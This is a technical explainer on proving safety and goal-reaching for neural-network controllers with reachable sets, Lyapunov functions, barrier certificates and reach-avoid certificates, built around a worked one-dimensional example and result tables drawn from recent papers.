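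Backward sets can be computed exactly for ReLU networks when the dynamics are linear. For each combination of on and off neurons, the whole system is linear, so the backward set of a polytope is a finite union of polytopes. With the stabilising controller and no disturbance, the states that reach [0.4, 0.6] in one step are [0.404, 0.5], where the network outputs −2x, and [0.5, 0.604], where it outputs −1. A hybrid zonotope can store such a union as a single object. It is a zonotope in which some variables can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations connect the variables. The number of combinations can double with each neuron that switches and each further step, so exact computation is practical only for small networks and short horizons.

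### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC computes reachable sets forward from the starting states and backward from the target, then checks that the last forward set lies inside the backward set. In the one-dimensional example with u = −1 and E = [−0.55, −0.45], every state lies in [−1.55, −0.91] after 40 steps. The states certain to be in the target ten steps later form the interval (−1.67, −0.86), which contains the forward set, so every trajectory is in the target at step 50. For safety, FABRIC also checks that the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and that the last one avoids every state from which a violation is possible within the remaining ten steps.

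A purely forward analysis would work equally well here because the exact sets are available. In larger systems, the approximation error grows with the length of the forward run, and the last steps can take the most computation. In its tests, FABRIC computed only the final two to five steps backwards, because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one.

The table shows times in seconds for the largest network on each of the three problems that Akinwande and colleagues tested. FABRIC needs separate runs to prove arrival and safety, but one forward run proves both, so the last column compares FABRIC's total time for both runs with the time for the forward run.

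| Problem | Forward only | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 7.8 times slower |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 3.7 times faster |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 2.1 times slower |

FABRIC's headline sevenfold speed-up compares one of its two unicycle runs with a forward run that proves both properties. On the smaller unicycle networks, the speed-up for both properties together was just over twofold. FABRIC was compared with an older method by the same group, and CLIPPER has since outperformed that method. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on its unicycle problem, but the controller was different, so its time can't be compared directly with FABRIC's.

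### A proof about one network

A proof that E ⊆ R(π) depends on the weights of the network π, so it does not apply to a retrained network. A proof that E ⊆ R remains valid after retraining, as long as the machine and its surroundings match the model.

Reachable sets can also prove failure. If none of the approximations up to step N intersects the target, the network cannot bring the system to the target by step N, because the approximations contain every state the system could occupy. This proves failure only for that controller, and the starting states may still be in R. For example, the stabilising controller fails from [−0.1, 0.1], which is in R.

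The same caution applies to backward sets. Some earlier work computes the states from which at least one permitted control could lead to the target, while other work computes the states from which the network itself reaches the target. FABRIC computes sets only for the network, so a starting state outside them may still work for another controller.

All these proofs end at step N, so the unicycle's certificate does not guarantee that the car will be in its goal region at step 51.

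## What does a verified region of attraction prove?

A proof about a region of attraction covers all future time, whereas a reachability proof covers only a finite number of steps. The region is defined for an equilibrium, a state where the controlled system stays once it is exactly there. It contains every starting state from which the system converges to that equilibrium under the given controller.

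The one-dimensional system has an equilibrium at 0 with region of attraction (−1, 1) under the stabilising controller u = −clip(2x, −1, 1) and no disturbance. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the state shrinks by 1% a step. Between 0.5 and 1, the gap 1 − x grows by 1% a step, so the state moves towards 0. At 1, the control input, at its limit, exactly cancels the drift, and above 1 the state keeps increasing. Negative states behave symmetrically.

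Few systems allow such a direct calculation, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that behaves like energy. Let x⁺ be the state that follows x, and let S be a set that contains the equilibrium x*. The discrete-time conditions are

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state of S;
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) at every state of S, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

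These conditions prove convergence only if S is also invariant. Otherwise, V could fall during a step that takes the state out of S, where the conditions no longer guarantee that V keeps falling. A sublevel set S = {x : V(x) < ρ} is invariant because V starts below ρ and each step lowers it. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it tends to zero. If V is continuous and S is bounded, V can approach zero only if the state approaches x*.

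In the example, V = x² works. Between −0.5 and 0.5, each step multiplies V by 0.9801, but V decreases more slowly further out. The condition holds for all |x| ≤ 0.9 with κ = 0.0022, but for all |x| ≤ 0.99 only with κ = 0.0002. For every level ρ below 1, the condition holds with a small enough κ, and the sets V ≤ ρ together cover (−1, 1).

### How a verifier checks the decrease

The verifier α,β-CROWN works on boxes, but a sublevel set can have almost any shape. Requiring V to fall throughout a box B is too strict. On [−1.2, 1.2], for example, x² rises beyond 1, although (−1, 1) is a valid region. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore asks the verifier to prove that each state of B meets at least one of two conditions:

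- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the claimed region;
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and x⁺ is in B.

Requiring x⁺ to be in B matters when the edge of the box cuts off part of the sublevel set. The verifier uses bound propagation and branch-and-bound to prove the claim piece by piece.

It is hard to verify that V falls near the equilibrium because V(x) and V(x⁺) both tend to zero there, which leaves no margin for approximation error. Suppose that a verifier bounds them separately on a piece from a to b, with 0 < a < b ≤ 0.5. To show that V falls, it needs (0.99b)² < a², so the piece can be only about 1% as wide as its distance from zero. Covering the states from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes 390 pieces. Linear bounds need only about 16 because they preserve part of the link between V(x) and V(x⁺). But no finite number of pieces with a > 0 reaches zero, and a piece that contains zero always fails.

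One remedy is to add a small tolerance ε, which changes the condition to V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ε. This proves only that V falls to about ε/κ. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.01, the state must approach the interval [−0.01, 0.01] but need not converge to 0.

Another remedy is to exclude an inner set V ≤ c₁ and prove that V decreases only where it lies between c₁ and a higher level c₂. Every trajectory that starts in the outer set V ≤ c₂ then enters the inner set. In continuous time it also stays there, because to leave it would have to cross a level where V is decreasing. A discrete-time system can jump out of the inner set in one step, so the verifier must also check where the states in that set go next.

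Engineers usually find the certified level by bisection. They try a level, run the verifier, then raise or lower the level and start again. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoids these repeated runs. Its verifier searches the least promising pieces for counterexamples and moves c₁ or c₂ to exclude any it finds. Proofs already completed for other pieces remain valid because the new claim covers fewer states. In the one-dimensional example with c₂ = 1.44, the verifier might find x = 1.1, from which the state rises to 1.101. It would then lower c₂ to just under 1.21, and further counterexamples would lower c₂ towards 1.

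### Regions verified for neural controllers

The two-stage method trains a controller and a Lyapunov network together for continuous-time systems. The first stage samples states inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarges the training domain to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit. The second stage searches for states at which V fails to decrease and retrains the networks on them.

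The table lists the systems for which Li and colleagues obtained full proofs. The size is the volume of the region, averaged over five training runs. It is measured in the units of the state variables, so sizes can be compared only within one system. The times are for single examples. dReal is an older solver that many earlier papers used.

| System | State variables | Size of region | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
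|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 302.5 | 3.0 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 2,946.5 | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,169.2 | 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, large input limit | 2 | 122.0 | 3.8 s | 114 s |
| Path tracking, small input limit | 2 | 73.8 | 3.7 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306.1 | 76,443 s | no result |

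Going from two state variables to four raised the time from under four seconds to 21 hours. The continuous-time condition accounts for part of the increase because it multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics, and linear functions bound products poorly.

For three systems with six state variables, the evidence is a gradient-based search that found no counterexample. For one of these, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the verifier did prove in 58 hours that V decreases wherever its value is between 0.2 and 0.20001. Trajectories that start with V ≤ 0.2 therefore stay in that set, but the proof doesn't show that they converge.

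For a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, searches often found states at which V failed to decrease, even after prolonged retraining. More than a million simulated trajectories from the claimed region all converged, so the problem may be with V rather than the controller. Similarly, when cart-pole training stopped after the first stage, every trained controller passed the simulation test but none passed the search for counterexamples.

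According to the paper's abstract, the regions are 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, which used discrete-time models. By the paper's averages, the region for the double integrator is only 2.3 times as large as the best earlier one. The factor of 150,000 is for the planar quadrotor, where the larger region is unproven.

Certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, can also make verification faster. According to the tutorial, a planar quadrotor model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

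### When attraction implies arrival

In the one-dimensional task, the target is x < −1 and the constraint is x > −2. The region of attraction of the stabilising controller overlaps the true reach-avoid set, but neither contains the other.

| Start | In the region of attraction, without disturbance | In the true reach-avoid set, with disturbances up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1] | no | yes |
| (−1, 0.5) | yes | yes |
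| [0.5, 1) | yes | no |

The last row partly reflects the different assumptions about disturbances. Without disturbances, the constant input u = −1 would bring every starting state below 1 to the target, and the true reach-avoid set would be (−2, 1). The stabilising controller takes the starting states in the middle row to 0, so they need a different controller to reach the target.

A region of attraction gives a reach-avoid proof if the equilibrium lies in the interior of the target and the certified sublevel set lies inside the constraint set. The sublevel set is invariant, so trajectories that start in it always satisfy the constraint. The Lyapunov function V tends to zero along each trajectory, so the state eventually enters a smaller sublevel set that fits inside the target, and it stays there. There is therefore a single time after which every trajectory from the certified set is in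 the target.

Suppose the target were |x| < 0.1 instead. From any start with |x| ≤ 0.9, V has to fall from at most 0.81 to below 0.01. With κ = 0.0022, this takes at most about 2,000 steps. The slowest start needs only 322, and the bound is higher because it assumes the slowest rate of decrease at every step. The difficulty near the equilibrium doesn't matter here, since a proof that excludes an inner set is sufficient if that set fits inside the target.

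No controller can satisfy the first condition for the original target, because even full upward control cannot hold the system at a state below −1. The drone race's target also contains no equilibrium, because it requires the trailing drone to be faster than its rival, which means at least one of them is moving. Regions of attraction suit tasks such as hovering or balancing, where the machine should come to rest at its goal.

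### Adding disturbances and constraints

A persistent disturbance can prevent the state from settling at 0. Suppose the disturbance d in the one-dimensional example satisfies |d| ≤ D. Near zero, a constant d = D pushes the state towards D. Above 0.5, the controller can overcome that disturbance only if x < 1 − D. The system therefore converges to an interval, and the set of starting states from which it is certain to do so shrinks as D grows.

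| Disturbance bound D | Interval where the state ends up | Starts that are certain to converge to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the single state 0 | (−1, 1) |
| 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.2] | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| 0.4 | [−0.4, 0.4] | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

At D = 0.5 the two intervals coincide, so [−0.5, 0.5] is still invariant but attracts nothing from outside.

A Lyapunov function can prove this invariance. The condition in the tutorial allows V to rise by an amount ψ(d) that depends on the disturbance:

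V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(d), with ψ(d) ≤ κρ

If this holds wherever V ≤ ρ, and the next state stays in the box, the system never leaves that sublevel set. In the example, x⁺ = 0.99x + 0.01d is a weighted average of x and d, so its square is at most 0.99x² + 0.01d². The condition therefore holds with κ = 0.01, ψ(d) = 0.01d² and ρ = 0.25, and the sublevel set is exactly [−0.5, 0.5].

*Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) treats disturbances and constraints together. It starts from an invariant set A that attracts all nearby states. The safe robust domain of attraction of A is the set of starting states from which the system always meets the constraints and converges to A, whatever the disturbance. For D = 0.2 in the example, this domain is (−0.8, 0.8). The theory does not cover D = 0.5, because A then attracts no nearby states.

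They define their value functions on sets of states, because one step under an unknown disturbance turns a single state into a set. Let X be a set of starts and Xₜ the set of states reachable from it after t steps. Then

V(X) = Ψ(X₀) + Ψ(X₁) + Ψ(X₂) + …, where Ψ(Xₜ) = (largest α on Xₜ) × (largest γ on Xₜ)

α is zero on A and grows with the distance from it, while γ is positive where the constraints hold and infinite elsewhere. For a given starting state, the sum V is finite exactly when that state belongs to the domain. W = 1 − exp(−V) is therefore below 1 on the domain and equal to 1 everywhere else.

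In the example without a disturbance, α can be 0.01x², and γ can be 1 because trajectories from (−1, 1) never break the constraint. W is then 0.12 at x = 0.5, 0.65 at 0.9, 0.96 at 0.99, and 1 from x = 1 upwards. It rises because a trajectory that starts near 1 stays there for a long time, and each step adds to the sum. The two-stage method uses a continuous-time function of the same kind, due to Zubov, to estimate the boundary of its region.

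W also satisfies an equation that links its value on X to its value on X₁:

W(X) − W(X₁) = (1 − exp(−Ψ(X)))·(1 − W(X₁))

Like the undiscounted Bellman equation for reach-avoid sets, this equation has a wrong solution, W = 1 everywhere, which would mean that no starting state converges. Serry and colleagues prove that only one bounded solution tends to zero whenever the reachable sets converge to A.

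They train a network to approximate W, using 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences per sampled state. Random sequences can miss the worst case, so a separate proof follows, in three stages:

1. For an equilibrium, the linearised dynamics and a bound on their curvature usually give a small ellipsoid from which convergence is certain. This deals with the difficult neighbourhood without a neural-network verifier.
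2. The verifier enlarges the ellipsoid by proving that its quadratic Lyapunov function falls by at least ε a step under every disturbance, while the constraints hold.
3. The verifier proves the same decrease for the trained network between two levels, and that all states below the lower level lie in the enlarged ellipsoid.

A trajectory can stay between the two levels for only about (upper level − lower level)/ε steps. If the enlarged ellipsoid lies inside the target, the result proves that the system reaches the target by a deadline while avoiding unsafe states, under every permitted disturbance.

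Serry and colleagues tested the method on four systems with two or three state variables. Verification with the full disturbance took between 19.5 and 43 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. In three of the tests, they also trained networks without disturbances. These networks gave larger regions when the proof also ignored disturbances, but two of the three could not be certified when the proof included disturbances. The simple ellipsoids could be certified in all three tests.

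The neural network in these tests is the Lyapunov function, not the controller. One system, a pivoting rod, uses linear feedback, and the other three have no separate controller. The proof conditions depend only on which states can come next, so they would also apply to a continuous neural controller. The verifier would then have to bound both networks at once.

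## What do barrier certificates prove?

A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe state, at any future time. The system doesn't have to settle at an equilibrium or arrive anywhere. The certificate is a function h of the state that keeps the starting states apart from the unsafe ones. For a fixed controller, h must satisfy three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every state of the starting set E;
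- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x⁺) ≥ 0 for every permitted disturbance, where x⁺ is the next state.

A trajectory from E starts with h ≥ 0, and by the last condition h remains at least zero after every step. Since h is negative at every unsafe state, the trajectory never reaches one. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant set that contains E and no unsafe state. Finding h is the difficult part, but the conditions on it involve only a single step, so the proof covers any number of steps and avoids the errors that build up from step to step in a reachable-set computation.

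In the one-dimensional example, the unsafe states are x ≤ −2. Take the constant controller u = +1 and h(x) = x + 0.5. Under the worst disturbance, d = −0.5, the next state is 1.01x + 0.005, so

h(x⁺) = 1.01x + 0.505 = 1.01·h(x)

and any milder disturbance makes h(x⁺) larger. Every start at or above −0.5 is therefore safe forever. The same function works for the stabilising controller, for which h(x⁺) ≥ 0.99·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0. Here h can shrink, but it never becomes negative. The function fails for u = −1, which can take the state from −0.49 to −0.51 in one step.

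In continuous time, the state can't jump over the boundary, so it is enough to check that the motion never points outwards where h = 0.

Many authors require more than the third condition. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the conventional form, in which h must not fall at any step. With the stabilising controller and no disturbance, the state moves from 0.4 to 0.396 and h falls from 0.9 to 0.896, so h fails this stricter condition although the system is in no danger.

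Wooding and colleagues relax the requirement with k-induction. They let h fall by up to ε at each step, as long as it is no lower after k steps than it was before them. h must also be below −(k − 1)ε at every unsafe state. For example, suppose a state in the plane turns by 45° around the origin at every step, and h(x) = 1 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), which is at least zero on a square. The corner (1, 1) leaves the square for (0, 1.41), then returns to it at (−1, 1). With k = 2 and ε = 0.42, h is a valid certificate as long as every unsafe state has a coordinate of magnitude above 1.42. A disc would work as an ordinary certificate for this rotation, but for most systems nobody knows the right shape in advance.

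### Some safe input, or the input that the network chooses

A control barrier function drops the fixed controller. At every state with h(x) ≥ 0, it requires only that some permitted input keep h from becoming negative. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the usual continuous-time form for systems without disturbances:

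(largest rate of change of h over all permitted inputs) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary, where h = 0, some input must keep h from falling. Further inside, h may fall, but no faster than α(h). The discrete-time counterpart is h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x) for some a between 0 and 1. The stabilising controller satisfies this condition with a = 0.01.

A control barrier function proves that a safe controller exists, whereas a barrier certificate for π proves that π itself is safe. This is the same difference as between E ⊆ R and E ⊆ R(π). In the example, h(x) = x + 0.5 is a control barrier function because u = +1 is always available, even if the network outputs −1 everywhere and drives the state past −2. A control barrier function ensures safety only if something chooses a suitable input at every step, as a safety filter does during operation.

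### The safe-forever set

The safe-forever set contains all states from which some controller can meet the constraint at all future times, whatever the disturbance. In the example, this set is x ≥ −0.5. The barrier proves that these states belong to it. States below −0.5 are outside the set because, under a constant disturbance d = −0.5, the state's distance below −0.5 grows by at least 1% per step even with u = +1, until the state passes −2.

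The reach-avoid set is (−2, 0.5). The two sets overlap, but neither contains the other.

| Start | Can some controller guarantee safe arrival? | Can some controller guarantee safety forever? |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | yes, already there | no |
| −0.75 | yes | no |
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | no | yes |

At x = 0, one controller can guarantee arrival at the target and another can guarantee permanent safety, but no controller can guarantee both, because the whole target lies below −0.5, where permanent safety is no longer possible. An engineer who used a barrier certificate to approve starting states for this task would reject −0.75, although arrival from there takes at most 19 steps, and would approve 0.7, although no controller can guarantee arrival from there.

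The conflict disappears if the machine can stay safely in its target, as a drone can by hovering. A set of states in which the machine stays safe forever may then contain the whole target and the path to it, but the barrier still doesn't prove that the machine moves towards the target.

### Searching for counterexamples

Engineers increasingly train a neural network to serve as h, because a network can represent shapes that a polynomial of modest degree cannot. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so a proof is still needed. Engineers usually alternate between a learner, which trains the network with a loss that penalises violations at the samples, and a verifier, which searches the whole state space for violations. The learner adds each violation found to the samples and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain, but it is not guaranteed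 to end.

The verifier is often an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that there are none. The solver dReal handles functions such as sines and exponentials, but only to within a numerical tolerance. If it finds no violation, the condition holds, but a violation it reports may be an artefact of the tolerance.

An SMT solver also needs a formula for the dynamics. Wooding and colleagues derive one from a single recorded trajectory, given a list of terms that includes every term in the true dynamics. For example, with u = +1 and no disturbance, the one-dimensional system has the form x⁺ = ax + b, and two transitions from different states determine a = 1.01 and b = 0.01. The data must be free of noise, although Wooding and colleagues say the approach can be extended to noisy data. If an unmeasured disturbance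 affected one of the two transitions, the formula would be wrong, and the solver's proof would apply to the wrong system.

### Linear bounds on the barrier and its gradient

Solvers such as dReal become slow as the network grows, so Vertovec and colleagues use linear bound propagation instead. Their continuous-time condition contains the gradient of h multiplied by the dynamics. To bound it, they extend the propagation to the gradient, enclose the dynamics between linear functions, and bound each product with standard linear inequalities.

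The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function takes its lowest value over a simplex at a corner, so the program only needs to check the corners. If the bounds are too loose to prove or refute the condition on a simplex, the program splits that simplex across its longest edge and tries again.

Vertovec and colleagues verified six networks, all with the smooth activation function tanh, on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. Two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. Two more took 25 and 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on both. The larger of these had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Part of the speed-up may come from the graphics card, which dReal does not use.

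A network's size is a poor predictor of how long it takes to verify. The slowest of the six had only two layers of 64 neurons, but it took 36 minutes and more than three million simplices. The program needs the smallest simplices where h or the barrier condition is close to zero, so a function that satisfies the condition by a narrow margin is slow to verify whatever its size.

### An exact test for ReLU networks

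A ReLU network has kinks where its gradient doesn't exist. Some earlier verifiers assigned the gradient a value there anyway, and Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise this as lacking rigour in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. They give a condition for continuous-time systems that handles the kinks and holds if and only if the set h ≥ 0 is invariant.

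A ReLU network h divides the state space into regions and is linear in each one. In two dimensions, the boundary h = 0 therefore consists of straight edges. The set is invariant exactly when the system's motion at every point of every edge points inwards or along the edge. A corner belongs to two edges, so the motion there must satisfy the condition for both. In higher dimensions, the boundary has flat faces instead of edges.

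To find the faces, the program picks a starting state and an unsafe state and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates a point on the boundary. From the face at that point it moves to the neighbouring faces, then to their neighbours, until it finds no new ones. On each face it looks for the point where the motion points outwards most strongly. For linear dynamics this is a linear program. For nonlinear dynamics, an optimiser first searches for a violation, and if it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

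Ren and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that also avoids the problem at the kinks but examines every combination of regions that meet on the boundary. Ten regions that share a point give 1,023 combinations.

The table shows some of the results. The published figures have no unit, but they are presumably seconds.

| System | State variables | Neurons in the hidden layers | Verdict | Time |
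|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | valid | 3.9 |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 and 96 | invalid | 774 |
| Complex | 3 | 96 and 96 | valid | 19,686 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | valid | 9,993 |
| Decay | 6 | 8 and 8 | valid | 348 |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | valid | 19,842 |
| Decay | 6 | 12 and 12 | invalid | 31,113 |

Of the 24 candidate networks in the full results, the program proved 17 valid and seven invalid. The earlier method verified five, and on the rest it either reached no decision or ran out of memory. The new program was faster on all but one network, where its running time was 205 against the earlier method's 198, although Ren and colleagues describe it as consistently faster.

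Seven of the 24 networks were invalid, which is a good reason not to trust a barrier that has been trained but not verified. But an invalid barrier doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because another function might still satisfy the conditions.

The tested systems have the form "rate of change = f(x)", with no separate control input or disturbance. An analyst would have to include a neural controller in f to verify it this way, and the optimisation on each face would then involve two networks.

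### Verified value networks

Barrier conditions can also make a learned value function trustworthy. A value network trained on the Bellman equation never satisfies it exactly, so proving that it does is impossible. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) verify a weaker property that is enough for safety. Their task is avoid-only: the system must meet its constraint forever and has no target. For a fixed policy, they prove that every state the network marks as safe meets the constraint and that the next state is also marked safe. The marked set is therefore invariant, even if the network's values are wrong.

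Such a proof would be necessary even if training were perfect, because the exact solution of the discounted equation that Yang and colleagues use for training marks some unsafe states as safe. In the one-dimensional example with u = +1 and no disturbance, only starts at or above −1 stay safe. With γ = 0.9, the discount factor in their experiments, the exact solution marks every start from −1.91 upwards as safe. A trajectory from −1.91 violates the constraint, but the discount gives later violations less weight. The invariance check fails at −1.91 because the next state, −1.919, is outside the marked set.

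Training has three stages, starting with the discounted equation. Next, a gradient-based search finds counterexamples in large batches, and the program retrains the network on them. When the search finds hardly any more, the program uses an exact solver for mixed-integer linear programs, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is on. If the solver finds a counterexample, the search and retraining resume.

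Retraining tends to shrink the marked set, sometimes to nothing. To counter this, Yang and colleagues reward the network for including states that meet the constraint and enter the marked set in one step. They also penalise differences between the network's on-off patterns at neighbouring states, because a network with fewer linear pieces is quicker to verify.

They obtained verified networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on all nine of their tasks. The table shows five of those tasks, and its last column gives the share of the safe states that the network marks as safe, estimated from 100-step simulations.

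| Task | State variables | Search and retraining | Final proof | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

The robot arm has the most state variables but one of the fastest proofs, because its dynamics are linear. Finding the counterexamples took longer because the exact solver ran 15 times. In 14 of those runs, it found a counterexample that the gradient search had missed.

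Yang and colleagues compared their verified network for the robot dog with an unverified one that other researchers had used as a safety filter on a real robot. In the run they illustrate, the unverified network marked the starting state as safe, but the trajectory from it violated the constraint. The verified network marked every state on that trajectory as unsafe.

The solver accepts only piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics and constraints with neural networks fitted to data. In seven of the nine tasks, the proof is therefore about a fitted model, and it applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the fitting error. The policies are linear except for the robot dog's, which is a neural network whose effect is included in the fitted model.

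### What arrival requires

A reach-avoid proof needs safety only until the system reaches the target, so the barrier's third condition only has to hold outside the target. The barrier still doesn't prove that the system gets there. In the example with u = −1, the state can't jump past −2 from outside the target, so every start above −2 is safe until arrival. But from 0.7 under a constant d = +0.5, the state rises forever and never reaches the target.

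What is missing is a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches the target. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two requirements in one function V, the reach-while-avoid certificate. It must be bounded below and satisfy the following conditions for some ε > 0 and some α > β:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
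- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target with V(x) ≤ β.

Until the system reaches the goal, V stays at or below β, so the system can't enter an unsafe state. V has a lower bound, V_min, so it can't keep falling by ε forever, and the system must reach the goal. This takes at most about (β − V_min)/ε steps. Trajectories can arrive at different times, so this approach succeeds at x = 0, where a check that requires a common arrival time fails.

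Mandal and colleagues have no disturbance in their model. To include one, the last condition must hold for every permitted d. In the example with u = −1, let V(x) = x for x > −2 and V(x) = 1 for x ≤ −2, and choose any b between −1 and 0.5. From a state between −1 and b, the worst disturbance gives x⁺ = 1.01x − 0.005, so V falls by

0.005 − 0.01x ≥ 0.01·(0.5 − b)

The right-hand side is positive, so V proves safe arrival from every start in (−2, b], with β = b and α = 1. For b = 0, ε is 0.005 and the bound on the arrival time is about 200 steps, while the true worst case is 111. For b = 0.49, ε is 0.0001 and the bound is about 14,900 steps, although 504 steps are enough.

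The function V(x) = −ln(0.5 − x) gives a better bound. The gap 0.5 − x grows by at least 1% a step, so V falls by at least ln 1.01 a step everywhere between −1 and 0.5, and the bound for b = 0.49 becomes 504 steps. But no function can extend the certificate to the whole interval (−2, 0.5), because a fixed ε and a lower bound on V imply a single deadline for all starts, while the arrival time grows without limit as the start approaches 0.5.

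### A verified spacecraft controller

Mandal and colleagues applied their certificates to a small spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state has two positions and two velocities, the dynamics are linear, and the network commands a thrust of up to 1 newton along each axis. The craft must not exceed a speed limit that is 0.2 m/s at the docking point and rises slightly with distance from it.

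In the simulations of various networks, docking took at least 50 steps on average, so a reachability proof would have to follow the controller through at least 50 steps, while a certificate requires checking only one step. Safety was also much harder to learn than docking. In 4,000 runs, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of the runs.

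The proofs used a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a certificate network with two hidden layers of 30, trained together in a loop with a verifier. With certificates in the plain form, all but one run failed to pass verification within 12 hours. The successful run covered starting positions within 1 metre of the docking point along each axis.

Fixing V in advance in the target and the unsafe region made the task easier. The example does this too, by setting V(x) = 1 for x ≤ −2. The network then has to learn V only between the two regions, and the condition on the unsafe states holds automatically. With this change, all five runs succeeded for positions within 2 metres, two of five within 3 metres and none within 4.

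To cover more distant starting positions, Mandal and colleagues chained certificates together. Once a controller is proved to dock from within 3 metres, the next one only has to bring the craft from 5 metres into the region that the first certificate covers. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis, so the proof applies to five networks and a rule for switching between them. The quickest chain took 5.7 hours (20,641 seconds) and the average was 7.7 hours (27,860 seconds). Both figures leave out much of the computation, because they count only the fastest run at each of the first four stages.

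The task definition requires the craft to avoid unsafe states at all times, but the certificate places no condition on the craft after it reaches the target. The proof therefore covers safety only until docking, as in the reach-avoid property of Li and colleagues.

The certificate also gives no useful limit on how long the controller takes to reach the target. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷ and β to 1, and fixed V at −10 in the target. If V stays above −10 on the way, the certificate guarantees arrival only within about 110 million steps. Such a small ε also leaves little room for rounding errors in the verifier.

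More recent work extends parts of this approach. The certificates of Serry and colleagues allow for bounded disturbances, but none of their tests includes a neural controller. The linear-bound method of Vertovec and colleagues is much faster than an SMT solver, but so far it covers only safety, and they leave certificates for reaching a goal to future work.

### Polynomial certificates

For polynomial dynamics, an optimiser can find the certificate directly, without training or counterexamples. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and semidefinite programming can search for such a sum efficiently. This approach suits the growth condition of Wu and colleagues, under which v grows by a factor λ > 1 at every step until arrival. Their condition is closely related to that of Mandal and colleagues, because −ln v falls by at least ln λ whenever v grows by the factor λ. But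 v can start arbitrarily close to zero, so no single deadline holds for all starting states, and v can cover all of (−2, 0.5) in the example.

If the controller is a known polynomial, the search for v is a convex problem, which solvers handle well. If the controller has yet to be chosen, the condition involves the largest value of v(x⁺) over all inputs, and the problem is no longer convex. Wu and colleagues replace this maximum with an average over random inputs, drawn from a distribution they choose, and require the average to be at least λ·v(x). This makes the search for v convex again. Because the maximum is never below the average, some input still satisfies the original condition.

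The choice of input distribution affects the size of the certified set. The following examples use the one-dimensional system without its disturbance, with λ = 1.01 and functions v that equal c − x from just inside the target up to c, and zero above c. If the input is uniform between −1 and 1, its average is zero and the condition holds only for c ≤ 0, which certifies (−2, 0). If the input is −1 nine times out of ten and uniform otherwise, its average is −0.9 and the certified set grows to (−2, 0.9). If the input is always −1, the certified set is (−2, 1), which is the exact reach-avoid set without disturbance. A more flexible v could certify more with uniform inputs, since these have some chance of success from every start below 1.

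Wu and colleagues improve the distribution in rounds. After each round, they shift most of the probability to the inputs that are best according to the current v and leave a little on the others, a strategy they borrow from reinforcement learning. Each round is a new convex problem.

### When the disturbance is random

If the disturbance is random instead of adversarial, V only has to fall on average. This makes V a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. If V is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The certificate therefore limits the probability that V reaches the level of the unsafe states, rather than proving that it never does.

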